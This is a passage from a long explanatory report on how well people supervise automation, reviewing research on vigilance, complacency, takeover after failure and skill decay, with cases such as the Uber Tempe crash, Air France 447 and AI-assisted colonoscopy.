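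Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether observers lose sensitivity or become more reluctant to report. Observers nearly always become more reluctant, and in some studies they also lose sensitivity, especially when events come quickly and each must be compared with a remembered standard. But part of the measured loss of sensitivity may be an artefact. In an easy task people make almost no false reports, so growing reluctance can only reduce the hit rate (*H*), which lowers the calculated sensitivity. A third possibility is that the observer sometimes isn't looking at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of all three. *The vigilance decrement* reports that when other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

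Growing reluctance to report signals can be sensible. Craig reanalysed 30 experiments and found that people tend to expect too many signals at first, then cut back their reports to match how often signals really come. So some of the decline that worried the RAF may come from people learning that signals are rare.

In *Vigilance and Automation*, Wohleber (2019) reports that Peter Hancock blames the decrement on laboratory displays that bore people and take away their sense of agency, which real workplaces need not do. In Wohleber's account, Joel Warm and his colleagues reply that automation turns more and more workers into monitors, however good the display is. Hancock has a point about some jobs, since Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose ability to spot signs of cancer did not decline with time. But they also cite declines among drivers of automated cars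 and people doing surveillance, so the effect is not confined to the laboratory.

### A machine that usually works

Unlike people taking the clock test, who watched for the double jump alone, a supervisor shares the job with a machine that handles nearly every problem, which gives her another reason to stop looking. Human-factors researchers call it complacency when she checks the machine less than its actual chance of failure warrants.

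Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. The participants steered with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level and supervised an automatic system that watched four gauges. The gauges went wrong 16 times in every ten minutes. The system usually corrected the fault, and participants were supposed to notice when it didn't and press a key. For some participants, the system corrected the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

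In a 1993 paper, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh report that participants with the alternating system soon learned to catch its failures, detecting more than 80 per cent of them after the fourth block. Those with the constant system detected far fewer. The gap opened after about 20 minutes under automation. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-system group improved but did not recover fully. People detected failures very efficiently when supervising the gauges was their only task. Detection suffered when they supervised a steady machine while doing something else, as most supervisors do.

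An automatic system that misses two faults in every sixteen is very unreliable by industrial standards. The researchers suspected that complacency could be just as serious a problem with a system that was at least 99 per cent reliable, but this experiment could not test that.

### Four hours with the drones

Most vigilance experiments are much shorter than a work shift. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) had people supervise several simulated drones for four hours. The software scheduled the drones, sometimes imperfectly, and needed human input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

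Participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer was an exception and spent most of the session attending to the drones, either fully or while doing something else. But the runner-up scored only 1 per cent lower despite being distracted for almost a third of the session. He switched back and forth, giving the drones just enough attention to help the software when needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

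The experiment shows that time spent looking at the screen is a poor measure of how well someone is supervising. MIT News reported that operators performed better with a little distraction, but the experiment cannot show that the distraction helped, because nobody assigned people to be distracted. The most capable operators may simply have been the ones who could look away without doing worse.

The runner-up's strategy also depends on having enough time to respond to problems. Suppose the grower checks her screen every ten minutes. If the boiler fails and the crop can survive for four hours, she will find out in time. If a picking robot reverses towards a worker and she has five seconds to stop it, the chance that she checks during those five seconds is 5 in 600, or less than 1 per cent.

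### In partly automated cars

Drivers of partly automated cars are nearly always in this second situation. The car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over within seconds.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, has studied what happens as drivers get used to these systems. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Ian Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could stay centered in its lane. After a month with this feature, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as at the start. They were also more than twelve times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove without help.

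In a 2024 study from the same institute, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. Over a month and about 12,000 miles with the system on, their cars issued 3,858 warnings to pay attention. Between the first week and the last, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the number that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64 per cent. The drivers had learned to respond just in time, usually with a nudge of the steering wheel, and then go back to what they were doing. (A later section considers whether better driver monitoring can prevent this.)

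Both samples are small, and a driver with her hands in her lap may still be watching the road. The studies also do not show that partly automated cars crash more often. In 2024 the institute and its sister organisation compared crash records for some Nissan and BMW models. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but they did not find a large increase in crashes either.

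The best-documented failure of attention happened on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. The operator spent most of those 5.6 seconds looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and looked up about one second before the collision. She had looked at the phone for about a third of the trip.

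The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against "automation complacency" among the contributing factors. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with a single operator some months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras in its cars. The operator had to watch for rare failures alone, on a familiar route at night, and Mackworth's results suggest that telling her to concentrate would not have been enough.

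Ordinary drivers have made similar mistakes. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US car safety regulator, closed an investigation of crashes involving Autopilot. In 59 of the 109 crashes where the agency could judge when the hazard became visible, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before the crash. These figures don't measure how often supervision works, because a sample of crashes leaves out every occasion when the driver looked up in time.

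In January 2025 the regulator extended its investigation of Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. In two fatal crashes at night, cars using it had hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour. The regulator reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to some stationary objects at high speed, to avoid braking for things that are not there. This is reasonable, but it leaves the driver responsible for responding to an event she may never have seen in years of motorway driving.

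Courts have also begun to divide the blame. In August 2025 a Florida jury held a driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver was using Autopilot when he reached for a dropped phone, went through a junction and killed a young woman standing by the road. The jury was deciding liability, so its verdict doesn't explain why he stopped watching.

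### Better advice, less effort

Attention can also drift when supervisors have time to think, as office workers do when they check a machine's recommendations. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and randomly assigned some of them to receive recommendations from a better or a worse AI system. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically. Their assessments were also less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI, who made more effort and got better at working with it. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

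Parasuraman and colleagues had found no such effect of reliability. In their simulation, people whose system had constant reliability did equally badly whether it caught 9 or 14 of every 16 faults, although the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a difference. Dell'Acqua's result comes from one task and the AI of 2022, and it does not mean that worse AI is generally better. If a system is good enough, its advice will beat the recruiter's own judgement however hard she tries. The danger arises when the AI is good enough to make effort feel pointless but still makes mistakes that a person could catch.

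### When is it sensible to look less?

These recruiters and drivers may have had good reason to pay less attention, because attention is limited and a machine that fails once a year needs less checking than one that fails every day. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki (2000) developed this argument in *Attention and Complacency*. A supervisor with several things to watch will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly, so missing one does not prove that she was complacent. To prove complacency, researchers have to show that she looked less often than she should have.

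How often the grower should check her software's actions depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose the software carries out thousands of small actions a week, one in 1,000 is wrong, and each takes her 10 seconds to check. On average she has to check 1,000 actions to find an error, which takes about 2.8 hours. If her time is worth £36 an hour, each check costs 10p and finding an error costs £100. If she recognises only half of the errors she looks at, finding one costs £200.

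In general, a check is worthwhile when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *k*, where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *q* the chance that the check will catch the error in time, *L* the loss it would prevent and *k* the cost of checking. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong and that a check always catches the error. A mistake in watering one row costs the grower £5, so leaving a watering action unchecked costs her half a penny on average, and a 10p check would waste money. If the software wrongly turns off the boiler on a frosty night, she loses £20,000 worth of plants, so leaving that kind of action unchecked costs her £20 on average, 200 times the price of the check.

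She is therefore right to ignore the watering, but it would be complacent to ignore the boiler too, even though the software is equally reliable at both and years may pass without harm. The same calculation applies to approving an AI agent's requests, which a later section discusses using a 2026 test of permission prompts.

The calculation assumes that she knows *p*, and usually she does not. If she has seen 300 actions in a row without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, since at that rate about 5 per cent of runs of 300 actions contain no errors. If she stopped checking long ago, she knows only about the errors that were noticeable without a check. She can guard against this by checking one action in 20 at random, at an average cost of half a penny per action. If a software update then raises the error rate to 1 in 50, she can expect to find an error after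 about 50 checks, by which time the software will have carried out about 1,000 actions.

Real supervisors don't seem to follow this calculation closely. In the flight simulation, people with the alternating system caught far more failures than people with the constant one, yet they steered and managed fuel just as well. People with the constant system could apparently have checked more without doing worse at their other tasks. They had some reason not to, because the experimenters had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, and a fault they missed corrected itself after ten seconds.

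Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe experiments that come closer to what Moray and Inagaki asked for, because they recorded participants' checks. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system, and when something broke, a computer aid gave a diagnosis. They could verify it by clicking to open the relevant readings, usually two to four. In two earlier studies, 21 per cent and 75 per cent of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed. A few had but followed the aid anyway, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people look at contradictory readings without taking them in.

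The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* finds complacency in experts as well as novices and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it. Seeing the machine fail does change people's behaviour. Manzey and colleagues found that failures affected people more strongly than a record of good performance did, and that participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were especially likely to accept its diagnosis unchecked. If software makes one error per 1,000 actions on average, a supervisor who has checked 300 actions still has a 74 per cent chance of having seen no errors.

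## Are supervisors worse at taking over when automation fails?

A supervisor can be watching the screen when an automatic system fails and still take over badly because she does not understand what she sees. In laboratory tasks, people who leave more of the work to a machine tend to cope worse when it fails. It is less clear whether this is also true of experienced professionals, and researchers have debated the question in print since 2018.

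Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, list several possible reasons for a slow takeover, including loss of skill (covered in the next section) and poor monitoring. They also name two ways automation could reduce even an attentive supervisor's situation awareness.

One explanation is passive processing. When the grower worked the vents herself, she had to work out where the temperature was heading before she could decide how far to open them. Now she reads the computer's decision and only has to judge whether it is plausible. Similarly, in memory experiments, people remember words they produced themselves better than words they only read. Remembering a word list is very different from running a greenhouse, but these results suggest why people might retain less from checking a decision than from making one.

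The other explanation is a change in feedback, such as the pulp-mill operators' loss of feel, smell and sound when they moved to a control room. Designers can restore some of this information by adding it to the display. If passive processing is what makes supervisors worse at taking over, a better display will help less, because they are still not making the decisions.

### Freezing the simulation

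Mica Endsley developed the situation awareness global assessment technique to find out what supervisors know. The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks questions, then compares the answers with the simulator's record. The questions test perception, understanding and anticipation. The grower might be asked for the humidity in the east house, whether the heating is keeping up, and what the temperature will be at four in the morning. She can't prepare because the timing is random, and her score doesn't depend on how confident she feels.

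Some researchers object that awareness includes knowing where to look. A grower who can't recall the humidity but could find it in two seconds gets the question wrong, although she might manage well in practice. Freezing also interrupts the work, which is a particular problem in a realistic simulation with a whole crew. One alternative is to leave the screens on, ask questions during the task and time the answers.

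Other experiments infer awareness from performance. If a supervisor follows wrong advice, the researchers conclude that she did not know what was going on. That may be true, but she might also have known and trusted the machine anyway. The researchers also can't use her poor awareness to explain why she followed the advice, because they inferred it from the fact that she followed it.

### Which parts of a task can a machine take over?

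Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. They compared five levels of control. At the first level, people decided without help. At the second, the program recommended a decision. At the third, it carried out its recommendation if the person agreed, and at the fourth, it did so unless the person objected. At the fifth, it decided alone. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide unaided.

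People who had been relying on automation took longer to decide after it failed, and full automation slowed them more than intermediate levels did. Awareness was lower in the conditions where decisions were slower. People who had used the automation knew the individual facts about as well as those who had worked manually, but they understood less of what the facts meant. They had evidently been looking at the information, which is a good reason to suspect that they processed it passively rather than ignored it. The experiment can't prove that poor understanding caused the delay, because the level of automation may have affected understanding and decision time separately.

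Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task more finely to see which parts people could most safely hand over to automation. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, had already described what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty students watched coloured boxes drift towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They couldn't eliminate all the boxes, so they needed a strategy.

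The work had four parts: monitoring the boxes, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Endsley and Kaber compared ten ways of dividing these parts between a student and a computer. In two ten-minute trials, the automation cut out three times, for a minute each time. In two other trials, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to ask questions.

Help with carrying out decisions improved performance most while everything worked, but losing it also hurt people most after a failure. Students who had been queuing up boxes for the computer to process were especially slow to recover. Kaber and Endsley suggest that they were concentrating on future boxes and paid too little attention to the present. In one of these arrangements, the student made every choice and the computer only worked through the queue, which is usually considered a low degree of automation. Similarly,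 a grower who programs a week of irrigation on Monday has made all the decisions herself, but may be slow to notice a dead valve on Thursday.

Surprisingly, students' answers to the awareness questions showed that they understood the situation better when the computer selected the option or helped to select it, even under full automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the lighter workload, which left students more time to look at the boxes. Making the choice themselves may keep people informed when they have time to think, as the passive processing explanation implies, but in a hectic task it can use up the time they need to keep track of events.

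### Eighteen experiments together

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They were testing what Wickens calls the lumberjack effect, the prediction that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails. The name comes from a saying that *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020; "DOA" stands for degree of automation) gives as "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall".

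The experiments measured different things, from tracking errors to diagnosis times, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment. They then calculated Kendall's τ (tau), which measures how closely two rankings agree by comparing every possible pair of conditions. A pair agrees if the condition with more automation also had the higher score, and disagrees if it had the lower score. If *C* pairs agree, *D* pairs disagree and there are no ties, then τ = (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*), which is 1 if every pair agrees and −1 if every pair disagrees.

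Tied scores change the denominator of τ to √[*N*(*N* − *T*)], where *N* is the number of pairs and *T* the number of tied pairs. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had five conditions, which make ten pairs. Suppose people recover best after manual work, worst after full automation, and equally well after the three levels in between. Recovery is then worse at the higher level of automation in seven pairs and tied in three, so τ = −7/√(10 × 7), or −0.837. The meta-analysis gives the same value for recovery in their experiment.

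Averaging τ over the experiments that measured each outcome gave these results:

| As the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average τ | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |

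The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result. The evidence for losses after failure and in awareness is weaker, and each result passes the usual threshold of 0.05 only on a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The fall in workload just misses the threshold, and may miss it by more than reported, because the published test statistic (*t* = −1.284 with 12 experiments) corresponds to a *p* of about 0.11. But the workload average counts Endsley and Kaber's experiment as a strong rise, whereas their abstract reports lower workload when the computer made the selection. If the sign is wrong, the average should be nearer −0.38.

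An average τ measures how consistent a pattern is, not its size. A value of −0.337 could go with a delay of half a second or half a minute. Two conditions counted as tied unless the original experiment found a significant difference between them, so a small experiment could easily miss a real effect and score zero. The awareness results also mix answers to questions asked during a freeze with indirect signs such as following wrong advice, which could equally be a sign of complacency.

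Onnasch and colleagues then suggested that automation becomes riskier at the boundary between analysing information and choosing an action, two of the four stages designers use to describe automation. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average for performance after failure was −0.90. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeovers matter. The grower, for example, would let software warn her about mould but decide for herself how to dry the air.

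The advice is plausible, but less evidence supports it than "six experiments" implies. According to the table in the meta-analysis, only two of the six measured performance after a return to manual control, and both came from Manzey's group in Berlin. They score −0.816 and −1. The other seven experiments that measured recovery average about −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few studies. The Berlin experiments may have measured recovery better than the rest, so they shouldn't be discarded. But other laboratories need to find the same boundary before designers rely on it, particularly since the students in Endsley and Kaber's study understood more when the computer did the selecting.

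### What happened with nuclear crews

Most of these experiments used students who had learned the task that day. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, by Jamieson and Skraaning, identified four that did not. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery from failure. It scored zero, which is weak evidence of no effect. Endsley later pointed out that the 20 controllers had tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (*p* = 0.14).

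Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews of three worked through procedures at four degrees of automation, from manual upwards, with software that could carry out some of the steps. During a test of the plant's pressure relief system, one valve stuck open. The software could not go on to the next step, and the crew had to close off the valve by other means. Later, another disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown made the same valve relevant again.

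The degree of automation made no detectable difference to workload or to how well crews dealt with the failure, and situation awareness rose with more automation. However, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 presentation of this and three other simulator studies, reports that operators felt further out of the loop and felt they cooperated less well with the software as it did more.

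Two of the other studies support the same conclusion. In a French simulator study, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without harming performance after failures, although the participants were mostly engineers working alone. In the second study, highly automated software brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the recordings for crews that had lost track of events and flagged 17 probable cases. After plant experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

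In the last study, Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, using the number of automatic devices involved and how long each was active. They found that they could justify almost any ranking. This is a more basic difficulty, because if experts can't say which of two real situations is more automated, an engineer will struggle to apply a rule about the effects of more automation.

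### The argument since 2020

Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test, mainly because the valve had failed rather than the software. Software that helps with faults should help when there is a fault, so they would not expect more of it to make the crew perform worse. They argued that a proper test needs software that stops working or gives bad advice.

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define failure too narrowly. Automation can also go wrong when it works as programmed but receives false data from a sensor. Endsley, who otherwise sided with Wickens in a commentary the same year, agreed that the stuck valve was a realistic kind of failure. The crews had to take over a step that the software could not complete. But the software stopped without misleading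 them, so the experiment provides little evidence about software that continues with the wrong plan and gives no sign of a problem.

The critics have a better case on situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues noted that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, a crew may have worked out what it had not understood earlier. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so the operators were not just recalling an isolated event. They also said that the 2014 meta-analysis had accepted much looser measures. Both points are fair, but neither shows what the operators knew when the valve stuck. The rise in awareness is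 therefore doubtful, although this doesn't affect the finding on performance.

Eight crews is also a small sample. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios. They estimated that the new analysis had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a statistical power of 0.94), and they again found no effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70). This makes a large effect in these crews unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter in a nuclear plant.

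Endsley also argued that crews who had dealt with one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that many crews did not learn the solution, and some never found it. Even so, repeated failures make surprise hard to study. Shayne Loft, another commentator in 2024, observed that people often miss the first failure of an automatic system and detect later ones more easily, yet most experiments, including Loft's own, present several failures in a session.

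Endsley thinks the accident record settles the question. In a list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, 58 per cent involved pilots who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. This shows that the problem affects professionals. But like the figures on Autopilot crashes, the list leaves out successful takeovers, so it can't show whether more automation makes the problem more common.

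The nuclear result comes from one kind of failure in one kind of task, so it does not overturn the laboratory findings. But it does show that a pattern found among students can't safely be assumed to apply to trained crews. Nobody in this exchange describes an experiment that would satisfy both sides. Such an experiment would have professionals face a single unexpected failure of the software itself and answer questions about their awareness as the failure unfolds.

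### Drivers with time on their hands

Unlike nuclear crews, drivers have little training and often only seconds to respond. In 2014 Joost de Winter, Riender Happee, Marieke Martens and Neville Stanton reviewed research on automated driving and found that automation could either raise or lower drivers' awareness. Compared with when they drove manually, drivers noticed more if they were motivated or told to look for things around them, and less if they turned to other tasks.

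Many supervisors turn to other tasks when left to themselves. In the reviewed studies, people in highly automated cars completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a display inside the car as manual drivers did. Drivers using cruise control that only keeps a distance from the car ahead completed 1.1 times as many, presumably because they still had to steer. Endsley explains some of the mixed results on awareness in the same way, arguing that automation frees attention and that awareness then depends on whether another task absorbs it.

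Studies of takeovers often measure how quickly a driver grabs the wheel or brakes after a warning. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 of these studies in 2019 and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers were slower when they had been holding a device such as a phone, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

These times can make drivers seem more ready than they are, because a driver can take the wheel before she knows what to do. In one simulator experiment, drivers got a warning either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Both groups could take over in a couple of seconds, but those with five seconds braked more and had less time to check their blind spots. In another, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain steady control of their steering, and a car on a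 motorway covers about a kilometre in 35 seconds.

Even a driver who is watching the road may not be ready to take over. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car then failed to avoid an object in its path, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers hit the object, and many of them had their eyes on it and their hands on the wheel. They saw it but expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would have classified them as attentive.

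Driving experiments test a narrow range of failures. A review by Kanaan and Donmez, discussed in the 2024 exchange, classified the failures in 93 driving studies. In nearly all the studies, the automated car reached the limits of what it could handle or stopped working. Only two used a failure that spreads from one part of a system to another, as when a faulty sensor misleads the software. Takeover times from these experiments may therefore be poor predictors of how long drivers take when they must first work out what has gone wrong.

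### Air France 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 faced that kind of failure. On 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

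One of the pilots took over at once, but pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Valid airspeed readings came back after about a minute. The captain returned to the cockpit, but nobody recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

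The BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, gave several reasons for the crash of Air France 447 in its final report of 2012. The co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, or in dealing with unreliable airspeed readings there. When the failure surprised them, their cooperation broke down, and they never connected the loss of airspeed with the procedure for handling it. This explanation is more complicated than the lumberjack effect alone, which would be that the pilots could not fly without the reliable autopilot they had been watching.

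The cockpit made the pilots' task harder. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no display showed this clearly. The flight director, a set of guidance bars on the pilots' screens, kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became very low, because the system rejected the data as invalid. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could make the warning start again.

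The pilots lost situation awareness, but hours of passive monitoring are only one possible reason. A crew flying by hand would have faced the same misleading instruments and had the same gaps in training. The BEA examined earlier flights on which crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions. Those crews often failed to follow the procedure too, but they kept control and landed safely.

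## Do skills fade, or fail to form, when people mostly watch?

The co-pilots of Air France 447 had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, so they could not have lost that skill by watching the autopilot. Discussions of "deskilling" often confuse skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use, with the failure to gain the ability, which may happen to people who start work after the machine arrives. The grower is at risk of losing skills that her young assistant never learned.

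Skill decay and failure to learn require different evidence. To show decay, researchers have to know how good someone used to be and rule out other reasons for worse performance now. To show that automation prevents learning, they need to compare beginners who work with the machine with beginners who work without it. A failure to train beginners, the concern Bainbridge reported, can stay hidden until the experienced people retire.

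Most research on disuse concerns people who stop an activity completely. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 review by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, which found that unused skills decay faster in mental tasks and tasks demanding accuracy than in physical ones. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures and picturing where the aircraft was. Stephen Casner, a NASA psychologist, told Inside Science that people rarely forget well-learned hand-eye skills, just as they rarely forget how to tie their shoes.

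A supervisor, by contrast, goes to work every day and can follow the task in her head while the machine does it. If she does follow along, that might be enough to preserve the mental skills.

### What airline pilots forget

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours each, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All said they had practised flying without an autopilot or flight director a good deal in early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes.

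The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. While arriving at the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 4 of 48 occasions with the autopilot and on 7 of 48 when flying by hand without guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When they had to abandon a landing and climb away, however, they made more speed errors with the flight director and automatic throttle on (12 of 32) than with everything off (2 of 32).

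The pilots had much more trouble when Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route, and asked them to navigate by radio beacon. Nearly all could still tune the beacons. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing by two nautical miles or more, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude on their charts. Only one pilot made no errors. The others often failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next, all of which the computer normally does for them.

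The experimenters also introduced instrument faults and secretly disabled the system that would have announced them. When an altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their altitude. When the airspeed readings failed, much as they had on Air France 447, 15 of the 16 slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots solved the problem after at most 2 warnings, while the rest had between 4 and 13.

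Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following the computer's work in their heads, and lose them when they let their thoughts drift. This is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might navigate badly for that reason alone, and nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation.

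The evidence that skills fade is strongest for beacon navigation, because all 16 pilots said they had once trained in it thoroughly and none still practised it. The evidence is weaker for diagnosing faults, since three pilots said they had never had much training in it. Pilots who practised diagnosing faults in their airlines' refresher courses did no better at it than the others, perhaps because the courses repeat a few familiar faults.

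Other studies compare pilots who get different amounts of practice. In Matt Ebbatson's simulator research, published in 2009 and 2010, recent practice was a better predictor of how well airline pilots flew by hand than total career hours. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared pilots at two extremes. The 27 long-haul captains had about 15,000 flying hours each but had averaged only 3.4 landings in the past month, while the 30 short-haul first officers had about 3,400 hours but had averaged 16.6 landings. The airline scheduled pilots to take part instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been unusually good. On a hand-flown approach, seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) exceeded the limits for a pilot's licence test. The captains' typical deviation from the guide beam was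 also more than twice that of the first officers.

The captains were 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft, any of which might explain the gap. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots, including short-haul captains and long-haul first officers. Whether a pilot flew long-haul or short-haul predicted performance better than any other factor, including rank. This makes age or seniority an unlikely explanation, although the aircraft still differed.

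These findings are compatible with Casner's, because his team counted only large errors, whereas Haslbeck's measured small deviations throughout the approach. A pilot can become noticeably less precise and still land safely. The comparison is also better evidence about practice than about automation, since pilots on both kinds of route use automation and the long-haul crews land less often. Haslbeck and colleagues describe more direct evidence about automation, a 1995 experiment by Veillette in which pilots used to automated cockpits strayed further from the ideal path than pilots used to conventional ones.

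Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* reports that many airlines discourage or even forbid flying by hand on normal flights, and that some pilots avoid it for fear that the flight recorder will show their mistakes. Pilots may not notice that their skills are getting worse. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline licence, though they had rated their own skills higher than that, according to Haslbeck and colleagues.

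### The Polish colonoscopies

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors judge one another by their adenoma detection rate, the proportion of examinations in which they find at least one. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when doctors who have got used to this software work without it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

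Four Polish clinics introduced the software at the end of 2021 for a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practising for 28 years on average.

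A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the doctors lost skill, because the detection rate depends both on how many patients have adenomas and on how often the doctors find them. If 40 per cent of the earlier patients had adenomas and the doctors found one in 71 per cent of those patients, the rate would be the observed 28.4 per cent. It could then fall to 22.4 per cent either because the doctors now succeeded in only 56 per cent of such patients, or because they were as good as before but only 31.5 per cent of the later patients had adenomas.

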